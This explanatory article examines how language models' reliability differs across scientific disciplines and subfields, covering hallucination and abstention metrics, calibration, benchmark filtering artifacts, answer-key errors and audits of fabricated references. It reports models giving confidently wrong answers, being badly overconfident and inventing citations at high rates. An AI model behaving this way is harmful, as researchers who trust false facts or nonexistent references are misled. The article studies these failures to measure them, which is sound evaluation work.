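# Uneven reliability of language models across scientific fields, and its consequences

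## What does it mean to say that a model is less reliable in one field than in another?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions, summarise papers and write. Researchers use language models to recall facts, find references, interpret data and weigh evidence. How often the output is right depends on the model, the task and the field. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence, such as spectra, gel images and micrographs. GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, got 61.7% of the organic chemistry questions right and 46.4% of the inorganic ones.

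That gap was measured on only 230 organic and 110 inorganic questions. The sampling error is therefore about 11 points either way at the usual 95% level, ignoring that some questions may carry both labels. The difference is probably real, but it could be anywhere from 4 to 26 points. A chemist who trusts the model on carbon compounds would probably get less accurate answers about metal oxides.

### How a model comes to hold facts

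A language model acquires facts by learning to predict text. In pretraining, the developer (the company that trains and sells the model) runs a huge collection of text through the program, which adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions of the next word. "The capital of France is" comes before "Paris" so often that good prediction requires the fact. The collection stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the parameters hold nothing later. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, stresses that the finished model still predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts, which is why a fluent answer can be wrong.

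Language models learn some facts more reliably than others. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast national capitals, which training text repeats often, with the birthdays of obscure people, which may appear only once, in an obituary. No pattern links a person to a date, so a model cannot work out the birthday from other facts. They prove, for an idealised case, that after pretraining the error rate on such arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, at least about a fifth of the answers about birthdays should be wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can lower the rate, because a model can learn to say that it does not know.

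Every field has some facts that appear in many texts and others that appear in few. Thousands of textbooks give the atomic number of iron, but the melting point of a compound that one group made in 1987 may be in a single paper. *CLADE* (2026) shows the effect of this difference with drugs. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly identified the disease a drug treats in 84% of cases where the drug's Wikipedia article named that disease, and in 44% of cases where it didn't. Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the training text here, but drugs with fuller articles are presumably written about more elsewhere too.

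All of this concerns closed-book answering, in which a model uses only what it learned in training. With retrieval, the system first looks up documents, by web search or in a database, and the model uses them to answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared the two in small models whose training text researchers can search. Closed-book accuracy depended strongly on how often the answer appeared in that text, and supplying documents weakened this dependence.

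Retrieval helps less when the difficulty is in the reasoning. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra web search and a code interpreter, its number of right answers went from 599 to 600, because 53 wrong answers became right and 52 right ones became wrong. A closed-book score understates how well a model with a search tool will answer simple look-up questions. The score is still informative, because a model that understands a field's terms and acronyms poorly also searches that field badly.

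### Accuracy, abstention and hallucination

Suppose a test question concerns the heating value of coal coke, and the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 is partly correct because it is less precise than the question required, and 28.0 is incorrect. The model may also abstain, which means stating that it does not know instead of answering, for example by replying that it cannot be certain without a reliable table. This example and the three formulas below come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of factual knowledge. In the formulas, c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and a the number of abstentions.

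- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. The net index, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now calls the net score, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100.

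An invented example shows how much the three can differ. One model answers 100 questions in field X and 100 in field Y, and gives no partial answers.

| | Field X | Field Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Abstained | 10 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 25% |
| Net index | 30 | 50 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 33% | 14% |

The model is equally accurate in both fields, but it gives researchers three times as many wrong answers in field X as in field Y. The bottom row is closest to what a user sees. One answer in three is false in field X, and one in seven in field Y. A hallucination rate of 75% is often misread as meaning that three-quarters of the answers are false.

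Real models can differ this much. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points more accurate, but these figures give it a hallucination rate of 99%, against 33% for the newer one, and a net index of −51, against −4.

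A test that counts only accuracy rewards guessing, because a guess has some chance of scoring, unlike an abstention. Under the net index, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues object that no single threshold suits every use, and they show that the threshold depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With that penalty, field X in the example falls to −30, while field Y is at +30. How much worse the model is in field X therefore depends on how serious an error is there. Scholars appear to favour some penalty. Most of the domain experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) preferred a system that admitted its limits to one that attempted an unreliable answer.

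Models differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, with an explicit option to reply that the species is unknown. Since no classification could be right, the hallucination rate was the share of names that a model classified anyway. It ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Gpt-5-nano is a small model, and the full-size gpt-5 had a higher rate of 2.5%, so a low rate on this kind of test does not prove wide knowledge of microbes.

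A low score may also reflect refusals rather than ignorance. In the test by Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.8% in organic chemistry and 12.2% in biochemistry, but it refused 500 of the 1,116 questions, and the scoring counted refusals as errors. Claude models tended to refuse questions on topics such as viruses and the structure of pathogens, so safety filters probably explain much of the gap. A refusal is no more useful to a virologist than a false answer, but it is less dangerous.

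### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration in several ways. The calibration gap is average stated confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. Because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others, the paper also uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Guessing blindly among four options and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models tested did worse.

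A highly capable model can still be poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove. Its average stated chance was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. Resolving a tenth of these open problems is a considerable feat, but the model's confidence was still about 51 percentage points too high.

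A model's calibration can differ between fields even when its accuracy does not. The answers a model marks "80% sure" might be right 80% of the time in one field and 50% in another. A user cannot correct for this without calibration figures for each field.

### Levels and tasks

Differences between fields appear at three levels. The broadest level is the discipline, such as chemistry, biology or law. Each discipline contains subfields, such as organic and inorganic chemistry. Regional literatures cut across both levels and include research about a particular country or region, or published there, in any language. Work on Indonesian fisheries is an example, whether in Indonesian or English. A test can detect a difference only at the levels it samples. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all their questions are in English and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries,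 so a high score on their test is weak evidence that a model is reliable on Indonesian fisheries.

Reliability also varies within a subfield. *LABEL* (2026) tested four small open models, closed-book, on what a drug treats and on when doctors must not give it. Granite-3.1-8B correctly answered 58.7% of the questions about uses but only 12.8% of those about contraindications, and the other three models also did better on uses. Larger models may well do better on both. Still, a respectable score for pharmacology could hide a weakness on contraindications, the gap that matters most to a patient.

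A model's reliability depends on the task as much as on the field. A researcher may want a model to recall a fact, reason from evidence, cite the literature, predict the result of an experiment, or judge whether a paper is sound and new. Reliability can vary across fields for each of these tasks, and the weak fields may differ from one task to another. The questions in *Science Edge Evaluation* require reasoning from images and measurements, so the gap between organic and inorganic chemistry is weak evidence about recall and no evidence about whether the model's references exist.

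Even recall involves separate skills, because recognising a fact is easier for a model than producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. They then tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, ordered from most to least written about. With very little coverage, the models could neither recognise nor supply the right answer. With more, they could recognise it, but they could supply it only when coverage was plentiful. A model can therefore seem reliable in a thinly covered field when tested with yes-or-no questions, but unreliable when tested with open ones. Similarly, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports that leading models accurately judge which research questions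 remain open, but that their ordinary answers dwell on earlier work and obscure what is still unknown.

### What an average hides

Most published scores average over all of this. Across the 28 models that Han and colleagues tested, mean accuracy was similar in chemistry (35.6%), biology (34.7%) and materials science (31.8%), but within chemistry it ranged from 41.6% for organic to 30.5% for inorganic. An overall score also gives more weight to fields with more questions. That test has 440 questions on analytical chemistry and 19 on physiology, so a model could get every physiology question wrong and lose less than two percentage points overall.

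The alternative is an error profile, a table of a model's accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions for each field, with sample sizes and margins of error. The invented table above is a partial profile that lacks the margins of error, which are wide. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 60% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The hallucination rate in field X is uncertain by about 13 points, because it is calculated from only the 40 questions that the model did not get right. GPT-6 Astra's 52.6% on the 19 physiology questions in *Science Edge Evaluation* is uncertain by more than 20 points. A profile with hundreds of fields would need either a very large test or a warning that many of its rows are too uncertain to be very informative.

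Specialists can partly make up for a missing profile by noticing errors. The computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) most often caught false answers about coding and other technical topics. This may be because they had studied the area, or because they asked the models more technical questions. They missed subtler faults, such as flawed reasoning, that took expertise to spot. Challenging the model was an unreliable check, because it sometimes repeated the error and sometimes apologised and agreed without resolving anything. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), drawing on earlier research, reports that novices struggle to ask good questions and pick out the relevant results, as well as to verify what they get.

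A search engine doesn't make an outsider a competent checker either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, Artificial Analysis reports that experts with PhDs scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34% with access to the web.

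## How much does accuracy differ between disciplines?

The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring disciplines ranges from 8 to 32 percentage points, depending on the test and the models. Which disciplines score highest and lowest also varies by test, and part of each gap comes from the questions rather than the models.

### Recalling facts

The broadest test of recall is AA-Omniscience, which is closed-book and whose scoring formulas appear above. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose domains that matter economically (together they account for 44% of US wages) and where people increasingly use language models. As a result, all of natural science shares one domain with engineering and mathematics.

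An automated system that runs on GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and then rewrites or discards the ambiguous ones. For example, many cases have addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, so the system narrowed a question on the topic to a 2020 Privy Council case. Every answer is short and exact, such as a name, a number or a date. Jackson and colleagues also try the questions on models from many laboratories and use the results to keep the test hard. They instruct each model to say it doesn't know rather than give a wrong answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, grades the replies against the reference answers.

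In November 2025, models from three laboratories led the six domains. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models also had specialities. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, so its overall rank understated its value to scientists.

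Scores have risen steeply since November 2025, when the best overall net index was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, on a scale from −100 to 100. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43, according to the results page that Jackson and colleagues maintain. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Its two scores together imply that it answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly, or roughly one for every three it answered correctly.

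These results can help a lawyer choose a model, but they don't show whether models know law better than medicine. Artificial Analysis colours its chart of domain scores on a separate scale for each domain, from the worst model to the best, so the same shade of green can stand for different scores in law and in health. The questions it has released don't allow a comparison between domains either, because there are only about 600, or 14 per topic on average, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this is too few for reliable results by domain.

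### Predicting which approach worked

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report language models' scientific forecasting scores by discipline in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 research advances from January 2024 to March 2026, taking natural-science papers from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and artificial intelligence (AI) papers from lists of popular work. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, turned the abstracts into questions, and Grok-3, an xAI model, removed the faulty ones.

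Each multiple-choice question presents a scientific problem and four technical approaches, and the model must pick the approach that led to the advance. One question is how to make opioids relieve pain better without further slowing breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 chose drugs that activate the receptor less efficiently, but the published answer was drugs that favour one direction of a chemical exchange at the receptor. The table gives accuracy by field for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, and Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta. It leaves out a mixed category of 58 questions.

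| Field | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental science | 185 | 89.7% | 52.5% |
| Physics | 325 | 84.0% | 42.5% |
| Materials science | 356 | 83.1% | 32.2% |
| Neuroscience | 351 | 82.9% | 53.2% |
| Chemistry | 185 | 82.2% | 33.0% |
| Biology | 1,058 | 81.9% | 52.2% |
| Artificial intelligence | 964 | 81.7% | 33.2% |
| Medicine | 646 | 76.9% | 44.3% |

GPT-5.4 is more accurate than Llama 3.3, but whether its accuracy is also more even across fields depends on the measure. Its error rate ranges from 10.3% on environmental questions to 23.1% on medical ones, a difference of 12.8 percentage points. Llama 3.3's ranges from 46.8% in neuroscience to 67.8% in materials science, a difference of 21.0 points. But GPT-5.4's highest error rate is 2.2 times its lowest, compared with 1.4 times for Llama 3.3.

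The gap in percentage points is the number of additional wrong answers per hundred in the weaker field. The ratio of error rates matters more to someone who has learned how far to trust a model in one field and then moves to another. A GPT-5.4 user who went from environmental science to medicine would see errors more than twice as often. As models improve, the gap in points will shrink almost automatically because scores can't exceed 100%, but the ratio can stay the same or grow.

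It is uncertain whether the two models differ in either gap or ratio. Sampling error is about 5.5 points either way for GPT-5.4's gap and 7 points for Llama 3.3's, which is enough to account for the difference between them. GPT-5.4's ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.5, and Llama 3.3's from 1.3 to 1.7. Comparing only the best and worst of eight fields also exaggerates both gaps. Without environmental science, which has only 185 questions, GPT-5.4's gap shrinks to about 7 points. Six of its fields have accuracies between 81.7% and 84.0%, too close to rank.

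Guessing also distorts the comparison. A model that picks at random scores 25%, so Llama 3.3's 32.2% in materials science is close to the lowest plausible score. If it picked at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it answered about 10% of the questions in materials science and 38% in neuroscience without guessing, which is a wider gap than the one between the raw scores.

The answers were also more likely to be in GPT-5.4's training data, which run to August 2025 and so cover most of these advances. Llama 3.3's training data stop in December 2023, before any of them. GPT-5.4's advantage from this seems modest, since it scored 79.2% on advances after its cutoff, about 4 points less than on earlier ones.

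The fields rank differently on other questions about the same advances. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, GPT-5.4 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing in every field, from 46.4% in AI to 53.8% in neuroscience. When asked to name the month of publication, it did far better in AI than in any other field, scoring 0.47 out of 1 compared with 0.12 in chemistry, although AI was its second-worst field on multiple choice. The timing scores may be a poor measure of understanding, because always guessing the average date scored higher than any of the models.

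Accuracy may differ even more within a discipline than between disciplines. The six models tested by Wu and colleagues averaged 72% on multiple-choice questions in chemical engineering, their best subfield of chemistry, and 29% in medicinal chemistry, their worst. Much of this 43-point gap could be chance, because each figure is based on about a dozen questions and the comparison uses the two most extreme subfields.

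### Analysing data

In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave models data sets from five fields and asked questions about them. They recorded the first mistake in each wrong analysis, because a score shows how often a model fails in a field but not what a researcher should check there. For the main test, GPT-4o invented scenarios, such as plants under stress, and a program generated the data from known equations, so the team could calculate the right answers exactly.

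On questions without answer options, average accuracy ranged from 39.2% in biology to 46.9% in environmental science. The gap between kinds of analysis was about six times as large, with models averaging 76% when describing data and 29% when predicting new values.

The fields differed more clearly in the type of mistake:

- In biology, models often chose the wrong method (29.8% of the questions where this error was possible). They knew which quantities mattered but applied a generic statistical procedure instead of one suited to the problem.
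- In physics, models had the highest rate of wrong variables (14.5%). They recalled the right equation but put the wrong quantities or units into it.
- In chemistry and environmental science, they often misjudged how variables affect one another (24.6% and 27.0%), for example by missing a threshold or a hidden common cause.
- In geography, they were most likely to misread what the question was about (9.9%).

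A biologist who uses a model for analysis should therefore check its choice of method first, and a physicist should also check the variables and units. The advice for physicists may become outdated sooner, because two small Llama models often chose wrong variables in more than 30% of cases, but stronger models did so much less. The stronger models still made errors in methods and relationships.

The ranking of fields is less useful than the list of mistakes. Each field has only ten invented data sets, and Shi and colleagues attribute the high score in environmental science to smooth variables and simple trends. Real environmental data can be much messier. Familiarity with the question types also had a large effect on scores. After training on a separate set of a few thousand similar questions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 5% to 53%, close to GPT-5.4's 58%. The model is unlikely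 to have learned five sciences from so few examples.

### Following instructions

The widest gap between disciplines comes from a test of how well models follow instructions, not how much they know. *SciMIF* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added instructions to about 500 scientific questions per field, such as to use a particular unit, round to two decimal places or write a molecule in valid notation. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, followed every instruction on 78.1% of the questions in materials science, 72.8% in biology, 69.6% in physics, 61.6% in geography and 46.3% in chemistry. All 11 models tested did worst in chemistry.

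All-or-nothing scoring inflates this 32-point gap, because missing one instruction fails the whole question. GPT-5.2 followed an average of 87.8% of instructions in materials science and 72.9% in chemistry, a gap of 15 points.

The instructions also differ between fields. Many in chemistry specify exact numbers of atoms, bonds or functional groups, whereas those in physics more often prescribe a method. GPT-5.2 followed 95.9% of instructions about method across all fields but only 68.6% of those about number. Chemistry's low score may therefore reflect more exacting instructions rather than weaker understanding by the models. Chemists need such precision, though, so the low score still gives them a practical reason for caution.

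Whether an answer follows instructions is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. In every model that Shen and colleagues tested for both, fewer than 30% of the answers were correct and followed all the instructions, while about 20% were correct but broke at least one instruction.

### Expert judgement and literature surveys

Some fields have no agreed answers to test models against. One is life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. Published estimates of emissions from bioenergy, for example, range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on what the analyst includes. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, therefore asked 17 experienced practitioners to judge answers from 11 models, most from early 2025.

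The practitioners reported inaccurate or misleading information in 37.2% of their 168 reviews. The rate ranged from 25% for the three best models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning was mixed in with its answer on the reviewers' screens. Reviewers could mark an answer down for a single flaw, and some did so because of its explanation or format. Donaldson and colleagues put the share of answers with factual errors at about one in five, so the error rate in this field nearly doubles under the broader definition. Few answers had more than one reviewer, so the study can't measure how often the experts would have disagreed.

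Whether fields differ can also depend on the measure. In *SurveyGen*, Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2025) had six models write literature surveys from retrieved abstracts, then compared them with 120 highly cited human-written surveys on the same topics, 30 each from biology, medicine, psychology and computer science. The differences between fields were statistically significant for shared wording and for how closely the section structure matched, but not for overall similarity of content or for how many of the human authors' key points the models covered.

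The two null results are weak evidence that the models were equally good in all four fields, because a study with 30 surveys per field could easily have missed a moderate difference. All six models had higher coverage of key points in computer science and psychology than in medicine and biology, which hints at a real gap. The differences in wording and structure may instead reflect the habits of human writers. If surveys in one field follow a standard format, a model can match them more closely without understanding the subject any better.

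### Where the rankings disagree

Different tests rank the disciplines in substantially different orders, which would be unlikely if models simply knew some disciplines better than others. Three tests report scores by field, and the table compares the fields that appear in at least two of them. Percentages in different columns measure different things, so only the order within each column is informative.

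| Field | Forecasting, GPT-5.4 (Wu and colleagues) | Forecasting, Llama 3.3 (Wu and colleagues) | Data analysis, average of models (Shi and colleagues) | Following all instructions, GPT-5.2 (Shen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 81.9% | 52.2% | 39.2% | 72.8% |
| Chemistry | 82.2% | 33.0% | 41.9% | 46.3% |
| Physics | 84.0% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 69.6% |
| Materials science | 83.1% | 32.2% | not tested | 78.1% |
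| Environmental science | 89.7% | 52.5% | 46.9% | not tested |
| Geography | not tested | not tested | 39.9% | 61.6% |

Biology is well ahead of chemistry in the Llama 3.3 column and for instructions, slightly behind it in data analysis, and level with it for GPT-5.4. Materials science comes last for Llama 3.3 but first for instructions, and it came narrowly last in Han and colleagues' test of laboratory evidence. Environmental science does well in both tests that include it, but one has only 185 questions on it and the other has unusually smooth data.

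Some disagreement between rankings of disciplines by accuracy is expected, because recall, forecasting and data analysis are different skills. But the ranking also differs between two models that answered the same forecasting questions. A claim such as "language models are weak in materials science" therefore needs to specify the model and the task.

### Why scores from different fields are hard to compare

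A model can score lower in one field than in another because it has learned less about that field or because the questions there are harder. Test designers have no common measure of difficulty for a question about contract law and one about protein folding. They usually judge difficulty by which questions existing models get wrong, and this can make the comparison worse.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe how they selected the questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote drafts, which were first tested on several leading models, and the organisers rejected those the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 drafts that the models got wrong,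 and experts then reviewed these. The filter kept early scores very low. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% and the later GPT-5 scored 25.3%, but by April 2026 the best model had reached 56.8% without tools, according to Wu and colleagues.

A hypothetical example shows how such a filter affects a comparison between fields. Suppose specialists write 100 questions in each of two fields, and a newer model can answer every question an older model could, plus some more.

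| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Draft questions | 100 | 100 |
| Older model answers correctly | 80 | 30 |
| Newer model answers correctly | 85 | 65 |
| Questions left after removing those the older model got right | 20 | 70 |
| Newer model's score on the questions left | 5 of 20 (25%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |

The newer model scores 20 points higher in field A than in field B, yet its score on the filtered test is twice as high in field B. The filtered score measures the newer model's improvement over the older one, and field A had less room for improvement. A low chemistry score on such a test could therefore mean that earlier models were already good at chemistry. AA-Omniscience has the same problem to some degree, since its designers also use models' results to keep the questions hard.

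The filter also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose five of the drafts in each field have a wrong official answer. A model that knows the subject will seldom give that same wrong answer, so all five will probably pass the filter. They make up a quarter of the questions left in field A but only 7% in field B. The field where the older model was stronger therefore has the less reliable answer key, unless the reviewers catch the mistakes.

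FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 and estimated that published research directly contradicts about 29% of the official answers. The exam's organisers later commissioned their own review and estimated that experts dispute about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, compared with about 15% across the whole public set. They also collected corrections through a public review after the exam's release.

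Errors in the answer key limit the score that even a perfect model could get. If 29% of the answers are wrong, a perfect chemist would score about 71%. If 18% are wrong, the score would be about 82%. On the organisers' figures, these errors would lower a perfect model's score by only about 3 points more in biology, chemistry and health than on the exam as a whole. On FutureHouse's estimate, the difference could be much larger, but its audit gives no matching figure for mathematics or history.

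The forecasting test has a milder version of the problem. People who checked a sample of the multiple-choice questions that Grok-3 had approved agreed with about 86% of the approvals, which suggests that roughly one question in seven is flawed. The checkers had expertise in AI, materials science and chemistry, so they were less able to spot a faulty medical question. GPT-5.4 scores only about 5 points lower in medicine than in biology or chemistry, and a somewhat higher share of flawed questions in medicine could account for the whole gap.

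### Comparisons that hold up

Comparing two models on the same questions in the same field avoids most of these difficulties, because hard questions and wrong answer keys affect both models. In the instruction test, Grok-4-Fast followed all the instructions on 53.2% of the geography questions, against 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In physics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, with 65.1% against 58.3% for Grok-4-Fast. Someone who needs precisely formatted answers has good reason to choose between these two models by field, whether or not geography is harder than physics.

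Such comparisons can still be biased for or against particular models. Questions that a model helped to write may favour related models, a risk that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge for AA-Omniscience, where GPT-5 generates and filters the questions. A filter built on one developer's models can have the opposite effect, because it removes questions those models would have answered correctly.

The gap between two models is risky to compare across fields. On the forecasting questions, GPT-5.4's error rate was a quarter of Llama 3.3's in materials science but about two-fifths of it in medicine. Progress may have been slower in medicine, but wrong answer keys could also explain some of the difference. If a tenth of the medical questions had wrong keys, even a perfect model would show an error rate of about 10%, and the ratio would understate progress.

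The other sound comparison is between a model and specialists in the field who answer the same questions. A model that scores 60% has outperformed specialists who scored 55%, even though 60% looks poor on its own. The difference between model and specialist scores could be compared across disciplines, provided that the specialists in each field were equally expert, tried equally hard and had the same access to sources.

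Wu and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same evidence. The people chose the right approach 67% of the time and GPT-4o 40%. The study covered only AI, so it does not show whether the model's shortfall was larger in fields such as medicine or chemistry. The human lead may well have disappeared since then, because GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o by 36 points on the full set of AI questions.

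## In which fields do models invent the most references?

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared four fields and found the highest rate of untraceable references in structural engineering (50.1%) and the lowest in language processing and artificial intelligence (26.6%). Both rates overstate how often models invent references, because more than half of the references that Naser counted as invented were probably real papers with errors in their details. The gap between subfields of computer science is more than twice as large as the gap between these two fields.

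References are a good test of uneven reliability because in every field, a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Researchers don't have to write an answer key or decide whether one field's questions are harder than another's, the two problems that distort comparisons of accuracy. The measure is the fabrication rate, the share of a model's references that match no real publication. Many papers call this a hallucination rate.

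### How an audit works

A typical audit has four steps:

1. The auditor asks a model for references, using the same wording for every field. Naser used 101 topics, such as fatigue in welded steel connections and the gut microbiome's links to mental health.
2. A program picks each reference out of the reply and splits it into title, authors, journal and year.
3. The program searches for the reference in databases of publications. Naser used Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.
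4. The program scores the closest record it finds and accepts the reference as real if the score reaches a cut-off.

Naser's score runs from 0 to 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference is classed as confirmed if it scores 80 or more, and as "probable" if it scores 65 to 79. The main results count only confirmed references as real.

A hypothetical example shows how much the classification depends on the cut-off. Suppose a model cites a real paper called "Fatigue life prediction in welded steel connections" as "Fatigue life of welded steel connections", with the right authors and year. The two titles contain eight different words and share five of them, so the title gets 37.5 points and the reference scores 77.5 in total. It counts as invented, although an engineer could easily find the paper. A reference with the exact title and year but entirely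 made-up authors scores 80 and counts as real.

Errors in extracting references from papers can also inflate estimates of fabrication. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects İlter's earlier finding that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers were untraceable. The original program read the papers as PDFs and lost some of the spaces, which joined identifiers to the text that followed. It also counted fragments of tables as references. When İlter read the bibliographies from the papers' source files and reviewed the doubtful cases, only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated.

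Nine of those 13 combined parts of a real paper with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine had the real paper's correct identifier, so a program that checked only identifiers would have passed them.

False alarms could also create a false gap between fields, because databases cover some fields better than others. Suppose models invent 3% of their references in each of two fields, and the databases lack 2% of the real works cited in one field and 8% in the other. An audit would report fabrication rates of about 5% and 11%. If models invented half of their references in both fields, the same differences in coverage would produce a gap of only 3 points. Comparisons between fields will therefore need better databases, or more checking by hand, as models improve. Audits are probably most likely to overstate fabrication in the humanities, which rely heavily on books.

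### Four fields compared

Naser audited 69,557 references from ten models. The fabrication rate was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The rate varied even more between models than between fields, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser tested small and mid-sized models and left out the strongest ones.

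The strict cut-off inflates all these rates. Of the references that failed it, 58.3% were in the "probable" group. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, and it found that 71 were real. Accepting the whole group lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, with individual models' rates ranging from 9.3% to 23.8%. Naser doesn't give the rates by field at the looser cut-off. If they all fell in the same proportion, the gap between structural engineering and AI would shrink from 23.5 percentage points to about 10.

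Some prompts also pushed the rates down by supplying a list of real papers and asking the model to choose five, which left little room for invention. The totals include these prompts, so the rates are probably higher when models have to recall papers from memory. The order of the four fields is more believable than any of the four rates.

Earlier work covers other disciplines but is now mainly of historical interest. *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review* (2024) compared five disciplines and found that models' references were most often correct in mathematics. Models may not invent references more often in the humanities than in the sciences. In a test of GPT-3.5 by Mugaanyi and colleagues, described in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), the model invented 27.3% of its references in the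 natural sciences and 23.4% in the humanities. But its DOIs, the permanent identifiers that link to publications, were wrong far more often in the humanities (89.4%) than in the natural sciences (61.8%).

### Differences within computer science

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, for references in 40 subfields of computer science. They used a program to look up the titles of 331,809 references, and it rejected half of them for differing from the closest real title by more than about a word or two. They then checked 400 accepted and 400 rejected references by hand, and agreed with the program on all of the accepted ones and 392 of the rejected ones.

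The table shows the average fabrication rate across the 13 models for ten of the subfields. Each figure is uncertain by about 4 points either way.

| Subfield | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Digital libraries | 80.2% |
| Networking and internet architecture | 73.4% |
| Game theory | 64.0% |
| Software engineering | 60.3% |
| Artificial intelligence | 57.3% |
| Robotics | 52.2% |
| Machine learning | 41.9% |
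| Computer vision | 33.6% |
| Computational complexity | 32.2% |
| Computation and language | 28.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 51 percentage points. The rate for computation and language is close to Naser's 26.6% for language processing and AI, but the rate for artificial intelligence is twice as high. This is partly an artifact of the test prompt, which contained example papers. Grok 4 Fast combined parts of them, so all its references in artificial intelligence were fabricated.

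A single model's rate can also be far from the average for a subfield. In hardware architecture, Grok 4 Fast invented 99.2% of its references and DeepSeek V3.1 8.6%. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest overall rate, at 14.2%, but its rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the catch-all category "other computer science".

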